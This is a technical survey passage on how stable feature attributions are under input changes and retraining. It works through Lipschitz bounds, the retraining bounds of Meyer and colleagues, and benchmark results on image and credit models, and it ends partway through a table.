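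Stability did not always rise with width. For eight-layer networks on MNIST, it at first fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues suspected the training time, because narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% and the widest only two. When they trained every network for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. In a test on simulated Gaussian data, they increased the variance until isoperimetry held only with a large constant c. Stability then no longer rose steadily with width, and it fell for the widest networks. A forecast based only on n, d and p would have missed both effects.

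### From the model to its attributions

The guarantee for SHAP limits the change in the scores to 2√d L per unit of input change, which gets worse as L grows. A lower bound on L therefore cannot show that attributions are stable, but it does restrict how good the guarantee can be. If a model with 3,072 features has L ≥ 3.9, the limit is at least 430.

For complete attributions, the floor on L also leads to a floor on instability. Bubeck and Sellke do not discuss attributions, so the following is a deduction from their law and not one of their theorems. As with SHAP, the changes in the scores add up to the change in the prediction, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the score vector moves by at least that change divided by √d. The Lipschitz constant of the attribution is therefore at least L/√d. Inserting the law gives

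√(nd/p) / √d = √(n/p).

The input dimension cancels because adding features raises the floor for the model but also spreads the change over more scores. If users see scores for m groups of pixels instead of single pixels, the floor rises to L/√m.

The input gradient is not complete, but a similar argument works for a smooth network whose output stays between −1 and 1. If the slope at some point is L and the curvature is at most K, the slope along the line through that point takes a distance of at least L/K in each direction to fall to zero. The output changes by at least L²/K over this stretch, and it can change by at most 2, so K ≥ L²/2. K must therefore be at least of order nd/(2p).

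### CIFAR-10 as an example

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose a network with 10 million parameters predicts 1 for dogs and −1 for everything else. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the scale of the inputs, the lower bound is √(50,000 × 3,072 / 10,000,000) ≈ 3.9 for the model and √(50,000 / 10,000,000) ≈ 0.07 for a complete attribution.

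| Parameters | Floor for the model | Floor for a complete attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.4 | 0.22 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| 100 million | 1.2 | 0.02 |

A floor of 0.07 means that, for some pair of images, the attribution vector changes by at least 0.07 times the distance between them. This need not change how the features rank, because the smallest change that completeness allows raises all 3,072 scores by the same amount.

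The omitted factors, including input length and effective dimension, change the floors substantially. The law assumes inputs with a length of about 1, but a uniformly grey image with pixel values of 0.5 has a length of 28. In pixel units, the floors are therefore about 28 times lower, at 0.14 for the model and 0.0026 for the attribution. If the inputs have length 1 and the effective dimension is 40, as it is for ImageNet, the floors are 0.45 and 0.008.

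The constants reduce the floor even more. One of Bubeck and Sellke's theorems gives all of them for a finite set of functions:

L ≥ (ε/100) √(nd/(c log N)).

If each of the 10 million weights takes 32 bits, the network can compute at most 2^320,000,000 functions, so log N is about 222 million. If 5.3% of the labels are wrong at random, σ² is about 0.2, and if the network fits all of them, ε is also 0.2. With c = 1, the floor is then 0.0017. Any model that outputs both −1 and 1 on inputs of length 1 already needs L ≥ 1, so this floor rules out no such model. The values of 3.9 and 0.07 therefore show how the floor varies with n, d and p, but nobody has proved them for this network.

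### What the floor leaves open

Many models do not fit the noise in their training data, and the law does not apply to them. Credit data is considerably noisy because whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that no application form records. If the lender stops training when the error on held-out data stops falling, the training error may never drop below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke mention such early stopping as a way to avoid the law's conclusion, and they note that experiments support this. They interpret the noise level, σ², as roughly the test error of reasonably good models, and the lender can only guess that error before training. To apply the law, the lender therefore has to predict how closely the model will fit, as well as know the sample size, input dimension and parameter count.

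Even when the law applies, it concerns the steepest point of the model, while a practitioner usually wants to know how stable a typical attribution is. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit every label and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient. Their example of a smooth fit uses n(d + 1) parameters to place a smooth bump at each training input, with the label as its height, and is zero everywhere else. In high dimensions, almost every new input falls outside all the bumps, where the model is useless but its gradient attribution is zero and perfectly stable.

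The law for classifiers is more relevant to typical inputs because class stability is an average over inputs. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 0.9, and the score is 0 at the decision boundary. Moving the image to the boundary changes a complete attribution by at least 0.9/√3,072 ≈ 0.016. When class stability is low, such changes occur close to typical images, though only in particular directions.

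These changes in the attribution are also appropriate, because the floor comes entirely from changes in the prediction, and an attribution that did not reflect them would no longer be complete. If two similar applicants receive the same probability of approval but completely different reasons, the floor is zero. The law therefore cannot be used to detect the kind of instability that is hardest to justify to an applicant.

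A large parameter count makes a smooth fit possible but does not guarantee one. A network with 100 million parameters can usually imitate one with 1 million, including its steepest slopes. Wu and colleagues state that a large parameter count is necessary but not sufficient. Von Berg and colleagues cite a result by Bombari and colleagues that it is sufficient in one simplified model of neural-network training, the neural tangent kernel, but not in another, random features. So a lender cannot rank two designs by their lower bounds or by their upper bounds, and networks of equal size can differ greatly in robustness.

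The lender cannot use the law to predict retraining stability. The law holds for all functions in a model class, so its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is the same for every training run. Two runs can produce models with identical Lipschitz constants even if one model relies on income and the other on the credit score.

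## Retraining on shifted data

A lender that retrains on newer data gets a different model even if it keeps the random seed fixed. Meyer and colleagues derive a limit on how much this retraining can change gradient attributions. The limit depends on a property of the data (how far the new dataset is from the old one), a training setting (weight decay) and part of the architecture (the activation function). They relate the change in the dataset to the change in the weights, then the change in the weights to the change in the gradient. They assume fine-tuning, in which training starts from the old weights and continues on the new data until the loss stops falling.

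### The distance between two datasets

To compare two datasets of equal size, Meyer and colleagues pair each old row with a new one, choosing the pairing with the smallest total Euclidean distance. Suppose three old applicants earn 30, 50 and 70 thousand dollars, and three new ones earn 70, 32 and 49. The best pairing has distances of 2, 1 and 0, so the average distance is 1. The published definition adds up the distances, but the proof averages them. For example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 23 features moves a row by about 0.47, but the sum over 10,000 rows is about 4,700.

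The definition compares only features, although the proof treats the label as part of each row. The definition has to include the label too. If every applicant's features stay the same but income stops mattering for repayment, the feature distance is zero even though the retrained model is very different.

Retraining can also leave a model almost unchanged when the data shifts substantially. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes an outcome equal to x₁ + x₂ plus noise. In the old data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. Every row moves by √2 ≈ 1.41, but the best model is x₁ + x₂ for both datasets. The attributions of typical cases still change, because x₁ now contributes more than x₂.

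The distance is also large between two independent samples from the same population. With 23 features it shrinks roughly as n^(−1/23), so ten times as many rows reduce it by only about 10%. A lender that replaces all its rows would therefore get a pessimistic limit even if the population hadn't changed. The new dataset also doesn't exist before deployment, so the lender has to use past shifts as a guide.

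### From the dataset to the weights

Let θ₁ be the weights that minimize the average loss plus the penalty γ‖θ‖² on the old data, and θ₂ the weights that do so on the new data. Let D be the average distance between paired rows, and L the largest rate at which the loss at θ₁ changes with a row. Replacing the old data with the new raises the loss of the old weights by at most LD:

loss_new(θ₁) ≤ loss_old(θ₁) + LD.

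Near its minimum θ₂, the loss on the new data is approximately quadratic, and the penalty contributes a second derivative of 2γ in every direction. Moving from θ₂ to θ₁ therefore raises this loss by at least γ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖². Together, the two statements give

γ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² ≤ LD + loss_old(θ₁) − loss_new(θ₂),

and taking the square root gives the theorem,

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(LD/γ) + C.

With L = 0.5, D = 0.47 and C = 0, the limit is 15 for γ = 0.001 and 4.8 for γ = 0.01.

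The constant C is zero if the new data are at least as hard to fit as the old. Otherwise it is √(Δ/γ), where Δ is the difference in loss. Meyer and colleagues expect C to be very small, but their assumptions do not guarantee this. Because θ₁ is optimal on the old data, C is at most √(L₂D/γ), where L₂ is defined like L but for the new weights. C can therefore be about as large as the main term.

Weight decay keeps the weights of any two models fairly close, however different their datasets are. A classifier with all weights at zero has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the optimal weight vector has a norm of at most √(0.69/γ), and two optima are at most twice that distance apart. The theorem gives a tighter bound than this only if LD is below 2.8, whatever the value of γ.

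The proof requires the loss to be quadratic all the way from θ₂ to θ₁ and training to return a unique minimum for each dataset. Neural networks often violate these assumptions. For example, the minimum isn't unique, because reordering the neurons in a layer gives different weights with exactly the same loss. Uniqueness is more plausible in fine-tuning, since training starts near one particular minimum. The proof also requires the loss without the penalty to be convex around θ₂. Meyer and colleagues infer this from the fact that θ₂ is optimal, but θ₂ is optimal only for the loss with the penalty, so the loss without it may still curve downwards.

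Even when the assumptions hold, the square root overestimates the effect of small shifts. For a quadratic loss, the weights move by at most GD/(2γ), where G is how fast the loss's gradient with respect to the weights changes as a row changes. Making the shift a hundred times smaller reduces this limit by a factor of a hundred, but reduces √(LD/γ) only by a factor of ten.

### From the weights to the gradient

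Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron, f(x) = vσ(wx), where σ is the activation function. Its gradient is vwσ′(wx). The derivatives of this gradient with respect to the two weights are

- wσ′(wx) for v, and
- vσ′(wx) + vwxσ″(wx) for w.

Large weights therefore make the gradient more sensitive to retraining, and so does a strongly curved activation function.

Meyer and colleagues define the gradient-parameter constant as the average norm of these derivatives, taken over inputs and over all weights on the straight line from θ₁ to θ₂. The average change in the gradient is at most this constant times ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖. For a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and standard normal inputs, they limit the constant to the average over the line of

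‖θ‖ + βφ(θ).

Here β is the maximum second derivative of the activation function, and φ is the path norm. Each path from an input to the output has two weights, and φ is the square root of the sum of their squared products over all paths.

The proof appears to omit a factor of √d from the last term, where d is the number of features. In the one-neuron example, this term is proportional to x, and an input with d standardized features has a length of about √d. With the factor restored, the proof no longer requires the inputs to be normal, as long as their average length is at most √d. For softplus, a second error nearly offsets the omission, because Meyer and colleagues use the parameter β as the maximum second derivative, when it is β/4. Correcting both errors multiplies the last term by √d/4. This is between 1.06 and 1.20 for 18 to 23 features, so the published formula is nearly right for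 their two larger sets of features.

For example, suppose a softplus network with β = 5 has 50 hidden neurons, each with incoming weights of length 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Then ‖θ‖ is 5, φ is 1.8 and the constant is about 14. With γ = 0.01 and the earlier limit of 4.8 on the weight change, the gradient changes by at most 67. But no gradient of this network is longer than 12.5, so any two differ by at most 25 and the limit of 67 is uninformative. The limit becomes informative only when D is below 0.065, which corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.014 per feature.

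Meyer and colleagues describe the bounds as sufficient but not necessary conditions for stability, and as "a tool to make qualitative predictions regarding specific modelling interventions". According to the bounds, gradients should change less with a smaller shift, stronger weight decay, a smaller L and a smoother activation function. The lender can choose the weight decay and activation function before training, but calculating L requires the first model, and calculating the gradient-parameter constant requires both models.

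### Tests on three datasets

Meyer and colleagues tested these predictions on networks with five layers of 50 nodes. On the WHO data (2,928 rows, 18 features), the networks predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. The old dataset covers the years before 2012 and the new one covers all years, so the shift is real, but the new data include every old row. For the other two datasets, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the training features. HELOC (9,871 rows, 23 features) describes loan applicants, and Adult (32,561 rows, 6 features) concerns personal income.

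For models fine-tuned on WHO, the average gradient change fell from 0.201 without weight decay to 0.122 with weight decay of γ = 0.001 and 0.010 with γ = 0.01. Replacing ReLU with softplus at γ = 0.001 reduced it further, to 0.096 for β = 10 and 0.070 for β = 5, although the results of individual trials overlapped. Test accuracy stayed between 91.8% and 93.2%.

These changes go in the predicted directions, but the theorem about the weights explains little of the effect of weight decay. It gives no finite limit on how far the weights move for γ = 0, where they moved by only 1.69. Between γ = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, the limit falls by a factor of at least 3.2 if stronger weight decay does not raise L, while the measured movement fell by a factor of 1.6, from 1.53 to 0.95. Over the whole range of γ, the gradient change fell by a factor of 20. A factor of 1.8 comes from the weights moving less, and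 the remaining factor of 11 comes from the gradients changing less for a given movement of the weights.

On HELOC and Adult, the weights and gradients moved further as the noise increased. But Meyer and colleagues also raised the fine-tuning learning rate with the noise, so that training would converge within 50 epochs (passes through the data). Part of the increase in movement may come from the higher learning rate. The advantage of softplus was slight on Adult.

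### How much of the gain from weight decay is shrinkage

As with input stability, part of this gain may only reflect smaller gradients. If two ReLU networks each have five weight matrices and no biases, halving all their weights divides both gradients, and the distance between them, by 32. The rank and sign of every feature stay the same.

This rescaling does not affect rankings. Meyer and colleagues use sign agreement, the share of one model's top-k features that are also in the other model's top k with the same sign. They also report how often all k features and their signs match. The table gives their results for WHO after retraining from scratch, with the same initial weights for both models. The last two columns appear to be for k = 3, and the softplus networks have γ = 0.001.

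| Network | Weight change | Gradient change | Sign agreement | All features and signs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, γ = 0 | 3.97 | 0.295 | 0.63 | 19% |
| ReLU, γ = 0.001 | 3.50 | 0.150 | 0.64 | 18% |
| ReLU, γ = 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 30% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 2.60 | 0.102 | 0.72 | 29% |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 1.97 | 0.076 | 0.77 | 39% |

The first increase in weight decay halved the gradient change but had almost no effect on which features ranked highest. The second increase reduced the gradient change by another factor of about 50, but sign agreement rose only from 0.64 to 0.73. The softplus network with β = 5 had the most consistent top features, although its gradients changed about 25 times as much as those of the ReLU network with the strongest weight decay. A lender that wanted applicants' main reasons to stay the same would therefore pick the wrong network if it chose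 by Euclidean distance.

Weight decay raised the share of cases in which no top feature changed sign between the two models from 80% to 95%. Meyer and colleagues recommend the smallest β and the strongest weight decay that do not reduce accuracy. The top-k results support both recommendations, but the gain from weight decay is far smaller than the gradient distances suggest.

The choice of explanation method mattered more than either setting. On HELOC with noise of 0.1, a ReLU network and γ = 0.001, the results for the top five features were:

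| Method | Sign agreement | All features and signs match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 1% |
| LIME | 0.66 | 7% |
| SHAP | 0.70 | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 90% |

Two random lists would have a sign agreement of about 0.11, so gradients are well above chance, but almost no applicant would receive the same five reasons after retraining. SmoothGrad also scored 0.94 or 0.95 on WHO for every network in the earlier table. Meyer and colleagues suggest that averaging over a neighbourhood makes SmoothGrad more stable, but they did not test whether it still captures the differences between applicants. They attribute much of LIME's instability to the limited number of samples, which would cause disagreement even without retraining.

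Scores from datasets with different numbers of features are not directly comparable. On Adult, gradients had a top-five sign agreement of 0.85, but with only six features, two random top-five lists would share 83% of their features on average, or 42% with the same sign.

### Training settings and model classes outside the theory

Meyer and colleagues found that the learning rate and the batch size affect stability, although neither would affect the final weights if training always reached a unique minimum. In experiments on HELOC with noise of 0.1, they retrained from scratch and compared the gradients after every epoch. Higher learning rates and smaller batches made the gradients differ more, while reducing the learning rate during training made them more similar. Reducing the rate too quickly stopped training after about 20 epochs.

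Training the original model for longer also reduced stability. When the original had trained for 20 epochs, the new model was most similar to it after about 20 epochs. When the original had trained for 60, the new model was still most similar to it after about 20, and further training only increased the difference. Meyer and colleagues explain these results by the paths that the two models take through the space of possible weights. Both start at the same point, and more or larger steps give them more opportunity to diverge. Stopping early therefore improves stability, but partly because the models have learned less.

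Fine-tuning avoids some of this divergence. On WHO with ReLU and γ = 0.001, the weights moved by 1.53 with fine-tuning and 3.50 with retraining from scratch. The changes in the gradients were much closer, at 0.122 and 0.150, so the distance between weights only loosely determines the distance between explanations. Neither procedure changed the initial weights, so a lender that also changes the seed would have to count the flips caused by that change as well.

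The theory does not apply to tree-based models, which have no continuous weights. Meyer and colleagues tested three kinds of these models on HELOC. Random forests were generally more stable than single decision trees. Making decision trees shallower improved stability when the noise was small, but not reliably when it was larger. For XGBoost's boosted trees, stronger regularization made SHAP scores more stable, while the results for LIME followed no clear pattern.

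### Limits based on predictions

For SHAP, Lin and colleagues limit the change in the score vector to 2√d times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. This limit does not involve the weights, so it also covers tree-based models. With WHO's 18 features, the factor 2√d is 8.5, so if the outputs differ by up to 0.1, the score vector can change by up to 0.85. Reordering the neurons does not affect the limit, because the outputs stay the same. They infer that attributions should also stay stable under quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, if the outputs barely change. They acknowledge that their bounds are often overly conservative.

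*TRACE* (2026) gives an upper bound on the change in a model's prediction error after an update on shifted data. The bound combines generalization error, the data shift and the change in the model's outputs. In experiments, the bound had a rank correlation of about 0.94 with the true change in error, so it was useful for ranking updates by that change. One of the paper's measures of data shift is the optimal-transport distance, which extends the pairing of rows to datasets of different sizes, such as the two WHO datasets. However, *TRACE* does not cover attributions, and two models with the same error can rely on different features.

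### Many rounds of retraining

Lenders retrain repeatedly, so small changes might accumulate. Caraker and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of retraining on data with a feature correlation of 0.9, adding 5% noise in each round. The rank correlation fell from 1 in the first round to 0.65 in round 10, 0.34 in round 20 and 0.18 in round 31, then rose to 0.42 in round 50.

The paper attributes the recovery to saturation of the noise. The number of rank reversals levels off, with 92 by round 10 and only 14 more in the last 19 rounds, but independent noise keeps growing in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The recovery may also be due to chance. If the simulation had ten features, like several others in the same paper, the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of 0.33, more than the difference between 0.18 and 0.42. The simulation also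 lacks a comparison without added noise, so it is unclear how much of the decline the noise caused.

On real transactions, the change did not accumulate in this way. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, used a fraud dataset in which the features shifted over time but their relationship with fraud showed no detectable change. The model was an isolation forest, which detects unusual transactions by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. Ozechi replaced the values of the five features that an old model's explanation ranked highest with medians, and measured how much the current model's score changed. The score changed 72% to 77% as much as it did when the current model's own top five features were replaced, and this share did not decline over four successive periods. For this comparison, Ozechi retrained the models on all data up to each period, so even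 in the last period about 60% of the training rows came from the original training data. This overlap may explain why the share did not decline.

Global feature rankings in large production systems also seem fairly stable from month to month. In *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models*, Khazane, Saad-Falco and colleagues (2026) report that the 100 most important features of recommendation models at Meta had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 and less than 12% turnover after one month. These rankings average over many examples, so they could hide larger changes in individual explanations.

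*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) compares a fixed XGBoost model with one retrained every month on a growing dataset of simulated card transactions. Wu uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much average SHAP importance changes from one month to the next. For all transactions, the distance averaged 0.012 with the fixed model and 0.037 with retraining. For fraudulent transactions, it averaged 0.057 and 0.074, so most of the change occurred even without retraining. Smaller samples also raise this distance, but it was still higher for fraud than for all transactions when Wu varied the sample size.

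## Learning to predict stability from past datasets and architectures

Bounds derived from Lipschitz constants, curvature or weight norms are usually too loose to predict a specific stability value. The statistical alternative is to measure stability for many combinations of dataset, architecture and attribution method, then fit a formula that predicts it for a new combination. If the formula used only information available before training, a lender could predict stability without training a model.

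### What the predictor needs

Each measurement needs a description of the dataset (rows, features, correlations, class balance, missing values, noise) and of the architecture (model class, depth, width, activation function, parameter count). It also has to record the attribution method, the kind of change and the measure of stability. The simplest formula adds up separate effects:

stability = b₀ + b_data · D + b_arch · A + b_method · M + error,

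where D, A and M describe the dataset, architecture and method. This form assumes that a change of architecture has the same effect for every attribution method. If it doesn't, the formula needs an extra term for each combination of architecture and method, and fitting these terms takes more data.

The right test of a stability predictor is its accuracy on datasets and architectures left out of the fit. Splitting the measurements at random makes the test too easy, because results from the same dataset end up in both the training and test sets. If 240 measurements come from three datasets, they contain only three examples of how a dataset's properties affect stability. A formula with an intercept and two dataset descriptors can then match each dataset's average stability exactly, even if the descriptors are irrelevant.

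### A regression on chest X-ray classifiers

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, fitted an additive formula of this kind. They trained three image classifiers (the convolutional network DenseNet and the vision transformers ViT and Swin-ViT), each with and without pre-training on other medical images. They applied four attribution methods to each trained model, which gave 24 combinations.

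The researchers measured how easily attributions can be manipulated, which differs from both input stability and ordinary retraining stability. They fine-tuned each combination once to move the attribution into the regions of the X-rays that radiologists had marked as diseased, and once to move it out. They then measured the difference between the two versions in the share of attribution inside these regions. A large difference means that the attributions are easy to manipulate. This measure is closest to a worst case for retraining, in which somebody deliberately tries to change the explanation.

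The coefficients below are for this share and for a similar measure based on the highest-ranked pixels. The intercept corresponds to a DenseNet with gradient attributions and no pre-training.

| Term | Share of attribution | Highest-ranked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Pre-training | −0.003 | −0.019 |
| ViT | +0.031 | +0.025 |
| Swin-ViT | +0.058 | +0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.026 | +0.029 |
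| SmoothGrad | +0.038 | +0.052 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.044 | −0.030 |

For a Swin-ViT with SmoothGrad and no pre-training, the formula gives 0.024 + 0.058 + 0.038 = 0.120 for the share of attribution, while the measured value is 0.174. Over the 23 combinations with a result, the average error is 0.022 and the average measured value is 0.058. The researchers fitted the formula to this same data, so errors on new classifiers would probably be larger.

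The additive form causes much of the error. Without pre-training, replacing gradients with Integrated Gradients reduced the outcome from 0.049 to 0.014 for DenseNet but raised it from 0.035 to 0.157 for Swin-ViT. The formula has to add the same 0.026 for both architectures.

The architecture coefficients have p-values below 10⁻³⁰, but Baniecki and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed. The p-values therefore show that these particular networks differ, and another training run might produce different gaps. The effect of pre-training is also uncertain, since it is clear for the highest-ranked pixels but not for the share of attribution (p = 0.15). The negative coefficient for layer-wise relevance propagation does not prove that this method resists manipulation, since the researchers report that the fine-tuning worked poorly for it.

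### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) provides a larger collection of input stability measurements. It tests four pretrained image classifiers: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer ViT-B/16. It uses images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (everyday scenes), and changes them in five ways: rotation by 15°, a shift of 20 pixels, higher brightness, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression.

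The attribution methods were Integrated Gradients, LIME, GradientSHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from gradients) and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients to give a coarse map of the important regions. With four methods, the suite has 240 combinations. Computing about 6.4 million attributions took up to about 200 hours on a graphics processor, without any training. A similar collection for retraining stability would also require training every network several times.

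The suite's score is the average of the structural similarity of the two attribution maps, their rank correlation (rescaled so that 0.5 means no relationship) and the Jaccard overlap of their top 100 scores, which is the number of positions in both top-100 lists divided by the number in either. A higher score means the attributions are more stable.

#### Why the prediction has to stay the same

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare two attributions only if the model's top class is the same for both images. If the class changes from dog to cat, one attribution explains the dog score and the other explains the cat score, so they should differ. Suppose two networks each have an average similarity of 0.8 when the class stays the same and 0.2 when it changes. If the class changes for 10% of images in one network and 50% in the other, their overall averages are 0.74 and 0.50. Without this condition,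 comparing the networks would mostly measure how robust their predictions are.

The condition also means that each network is scored on different images. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny kept its prediction for 68.3% of the rotated images and ViT-B/16 for only 35.7%. ViT-B/16's score may therefore come from easier images. Using only images on which all the networks keep their predictions would avoid this.

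The reported retention rates are also puzzling. On ImageNet, fewer than 0.1% of predictions were retained after the shift, the brightness increase or the JPEG compression, although about 70% were retained after strong noise. A rate below 0.1% would leave fewer than 40 pairs from 40,000 images, yet the paper states that even the smallest of the 240 combinations contains 553. Therefore, only the results for rotation and noise are reliable enough to use.

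#### Results

The detailed tables of the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* give these scores for ImageNet:

| Network | Integrated Gradients, rotation | Grad-CAM, rotation | Integrated Gradients, noise | Grad-CAM, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.471 | 0.726 | 0.642 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.466 | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.915 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.483 | 0.779 | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.497 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.822 |

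Grad-CAM had the highest average score on all three datasets, and LIME had the lowest. On ImageNet, the averages were 0.72 for Grad-CAM, 0.46 for Integrated Gradients, 0.43 for GradientSHAP and 0.33 for LIME. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps absorb small local changes. They conclude that method matters more than architecture, because the gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients averages 0.21, while the largest difference between architectures for a single method is 0.09.

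These averages include the combinations in which almost no predictions survived. For noise on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scores differ by 0.155 between ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16, while changing the method on ViT-B/16 changes the score by only 0.054. Under noise, the transformer ranks first with Integrated Gradients but last with Grad-CAM.

Rotation gave lower scores than noise, but this is partly due to the measure. The suite appears to compare the maps pixel by pixel without rotating them back, so an attribution that followed the object perfectly would still lose points.

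The differences between datasets are harder to interpret because the networks performed the task they had been trained for only on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they chose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for COCO they received a new output layer, apparently without further training. The published averages also conflict with the detailed tables. Integrated Gradients averages 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on ImageNet, but in the detailed tables every network scores lower on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet under both rotation and noise.

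### Three X-ray classifiers that change places

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Elangovan and Ting (2026) mainly argue that the stability of an explanation depends on the attribution method as well as the model. They compare describing stability without naming the attribution method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test.

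Their evidence comes from three convolutional networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. All three reached an AUC above 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the classes), with accuracies between 93.6% and 97.3%. The researchers trained only the new output layers for the first ten epochs, then also trained layers of the pretrained network for the next ten. They compared the attributions from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19, so they measured how attributions changed during fine-tuning, not how they differed between two independent training runs.

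They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points. All the networks are therefore compared on the same images, and no attribution changed because a wrong prediction became right.

Both attribution methods are variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each location in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ calculates its weights from higher-order gradients. The main measure is overlap, the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. The table also gives the correlation between the complete maps.

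| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable with both methods, so the ranking only partly reverses. The effect of switching methods also depends on the disease. For InceptionV3, switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ reduced the overlap from 0.720 to 0.404 on COVID-19 images, but only from 0.767 to 0.725 on images with lung opacity.

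The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of method. Elangovan and Ting describe ResNet50V2 as failing with both methods, although it has the highest correlation with both. One possible reason is that overlap favours maps that highlight large areas. Two unrelated maps that each highlight 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67, compared with 0.11 if each highlights 20%.

The stability order of DenseNet201 and InceptionV3 reverses between the two attribution methods, so a predictor that uses only the architecture gets the order wrong for one of them. A predictor therefore needs terms for the combination of architecture and method, as the chest X-ray regression also suggested.

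The same problem appears with transformers in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, which compares three convolutional networks and three transformers on 100 ImageNet images. With Integrated Gradients, the transformer EVA-02 is the least stable of the six, with a relative input stability of 134, compared with 42 for the next worst network. With SmoothGrad, EVA-02 is the second most stable, behind the transformer ViT-Base. The third transformer, DeiT3, is fifth with SmoothGrad, so the label "transformer" is not a reliable predictor of stability either. These comparisons between architectures all use images, so they do not show whether any pattern also holds for language models.

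Elangovan and Ting argue that one well-chosen method is not enough, because no accepted rule exists for matching methods to architectures and a result for one method does not imply general trustworthiness. They accept that different methods measure different things, and argue that a single method therefore cannot support a general claim. But a lender that always explains its decisions with the same method needs to know only that method's stability.

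They want research papers to test at least two mathematically different attribution methods, and regulators to require developers to name the method before certification. They also recommend architectures whose stability score varies little between methods, such as DenseNet201. Low variation is not enough on its own, since a network with an overlap of only 0.38 for every method would also have no variation.

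They hypothesize that dense connections, which feed each layer the outputs of all earlier layers, may explain DenseNet's consistency. That consistency does not hold in the stability suite. For noise on ImageNet, DenseNet-121's score changes by 0.27 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, while ViT-B/16's changes by 0.05.

### Thousands of architectures with the same training

To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, researchers need many networks trained in the same way. NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark for automated architecture search, provides them. Each network repeats a small block with six possible connections, each set to one of five options, such as a convolution, a skip connection or no connection. Many of the 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct networks.

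In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked all of them with small changes to the images designed to cause wrong predictions. Among networks with the same number of parameters, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from 20% to 41%. These networks also have the same training data and input dimension, so the law of Bubeck and Sellke gives them the same lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and cannot explain the difference. Most of the 20 most robust networks of this size placed convolutions one after another, and none had a convolution that directly connected the block's input to its output.

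Jung and colleagues then tested whether two properties could predict how all 6,466 networks rank by robustness. The Jacobian norm measures how fast the outputs change with the input, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures the curvature of the loss. Both predicted the ranking well for small attacks but poorly for larger ones, especially for APGD, a strong attack with many steps. This is as expected, since derivatives describe only the effect of small changes.

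A network chosen for its accuracy under one attack can also do badly under another. A search for high accuracy under a simple one-step attack found a network with 69.1%, almost the best possible 69.2%. Under APGD with the same limit on changes to the input, that network had 23% accuracy, while the best network in the collection had 54%.

These results all concern the robustness of predictions, not of attributions. But a predictor of attribution stability would need a collection designed like this one, which covers every architecture in a defined set, all trained the same way. Researchers could compute attributions for these networks without retraining them.

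### Controlled experiments on dataset properties

Real datasets differ in many properties at once, so experiments that change one property at a time are more informative. Caraker and colleagues simulated ten features in two groups of five, which gives 20 pairs of correlated features. They trained 30 models per setting and counted the pairs whose order was unstable.

| Setting | Unstable pairs (of 20) |
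|---|---|
| Correlation 0.8, equal classes | 7 |
| Correlation 0.8, classes 1:3 | 19 |
| Correlation 0.8, classes 1:5 to 1:20 | 20 |
| Correlation 0.9, no missing values | 12 |
| Correlation 0.9, 5% missing, depending on observed values | 17 |
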